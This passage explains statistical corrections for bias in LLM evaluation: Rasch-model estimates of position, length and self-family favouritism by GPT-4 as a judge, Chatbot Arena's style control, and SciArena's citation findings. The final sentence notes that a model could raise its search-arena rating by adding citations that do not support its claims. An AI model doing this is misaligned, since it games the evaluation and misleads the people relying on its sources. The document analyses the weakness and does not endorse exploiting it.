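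Affinity is a judge's tendency to favour a particular model. Their hybrid fit also uses scores that judges give to single answers, such as marks out of ten. For these, it uses a many-facet Rasch model:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − b − α − τₖ

The τₖ terms let some steps between marks be harder than others. The fit multiplies the likelihood of the comparisons by the likelihood of the scores, each raised to the power of one-half, so in this method too, the researchers chose how much weight each source gets.

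Katoch and colleagues applied it to MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, using comparisons and scores from GPT-4. They also included a term for answer length.

| Effect | Estimate, in logits | Chance of winning against an equal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing first | −0.165 | 46% |
| Being longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | 54% |
| Coming from the judge's model family | +0.411 | 60% |

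The 95% confidence interval for the length effect is 0.058 to 0.268. The printed interval for the position effect is −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint because an interval centred on the estimate would end near −0.077. The family effect has no interval, and the table of estimates has no figure for severity.

Position bias can change a ranking if some models appear first more often than others. On MT-Bench, Claude v1 usually appeared second and Llama 13B usually appeared first. The estimated bias would give a model that always appeared second a 57-point Elo advantage over one that always appeared first. Showing every pair in both orders would remove this advantage without a statistical correction.

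The corrected ranking and an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. This shows that the correction matters, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is more accurate. The family effect is especially hard to establish. If GPT-4 is the only judge, favouritism towards GPT models can't be distinguished from those models being better. The correction also raised the estimated abilities of models from the judge's family, whereas removing favouritism alone should lower them.

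Human ratings can help separate a judge's bias from real quality. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* treats human preference as the target and models how AI judges differ from it. In tests with six AI judges and two benchmarks, it reports closer agreement with human ratings after correcting for these differences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a slope, so that less reliable judges count for less. Without human ratings or an answer key, though, a method like this could also give little weight to an expert who disagrees with the other judges for good reason.

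### Adjusting for style

Voters may also favour long or heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for this called style control. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, it adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry fit:

logit(A preferred to B) = θ_A − θ_B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × difference in headers + …

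The other two features are bold text and lists. The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by their total. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 520 and 500 tokens than between answers of 40 and 20.

Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and one model's answers are always three times as long as its opponents'. The length difference is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so length adds 0.25 logits, or 43 Elo points. Style control subtracts those points from the model's lead.

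Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjusted rating estimates how often people would prefer a model if both answers had the same style.

The adjustment can overcorrect for length, since some answers are better because they are longer. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, and the fit can't show how much of its success comes from length alone. An experiment that randomly varied the length of answers while keeping their content the same would give a better estimate.

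Arenas can also reduce differences in style before anyone votes. SciArena asks models for plain text and uses another AI model to make the formatting consistent. Zhao and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.14 in SciArena, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 in three other arenas. SciArena's voters are researchers, so their expertise may also explain part of the difference. These voters favoured answers with supporting citations and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones, whereas voters in a general search arena rewarded relevant and irrelevant citations almost equally. A model could therefore raise its rating in the search arena by adding citations that don't support its claims.
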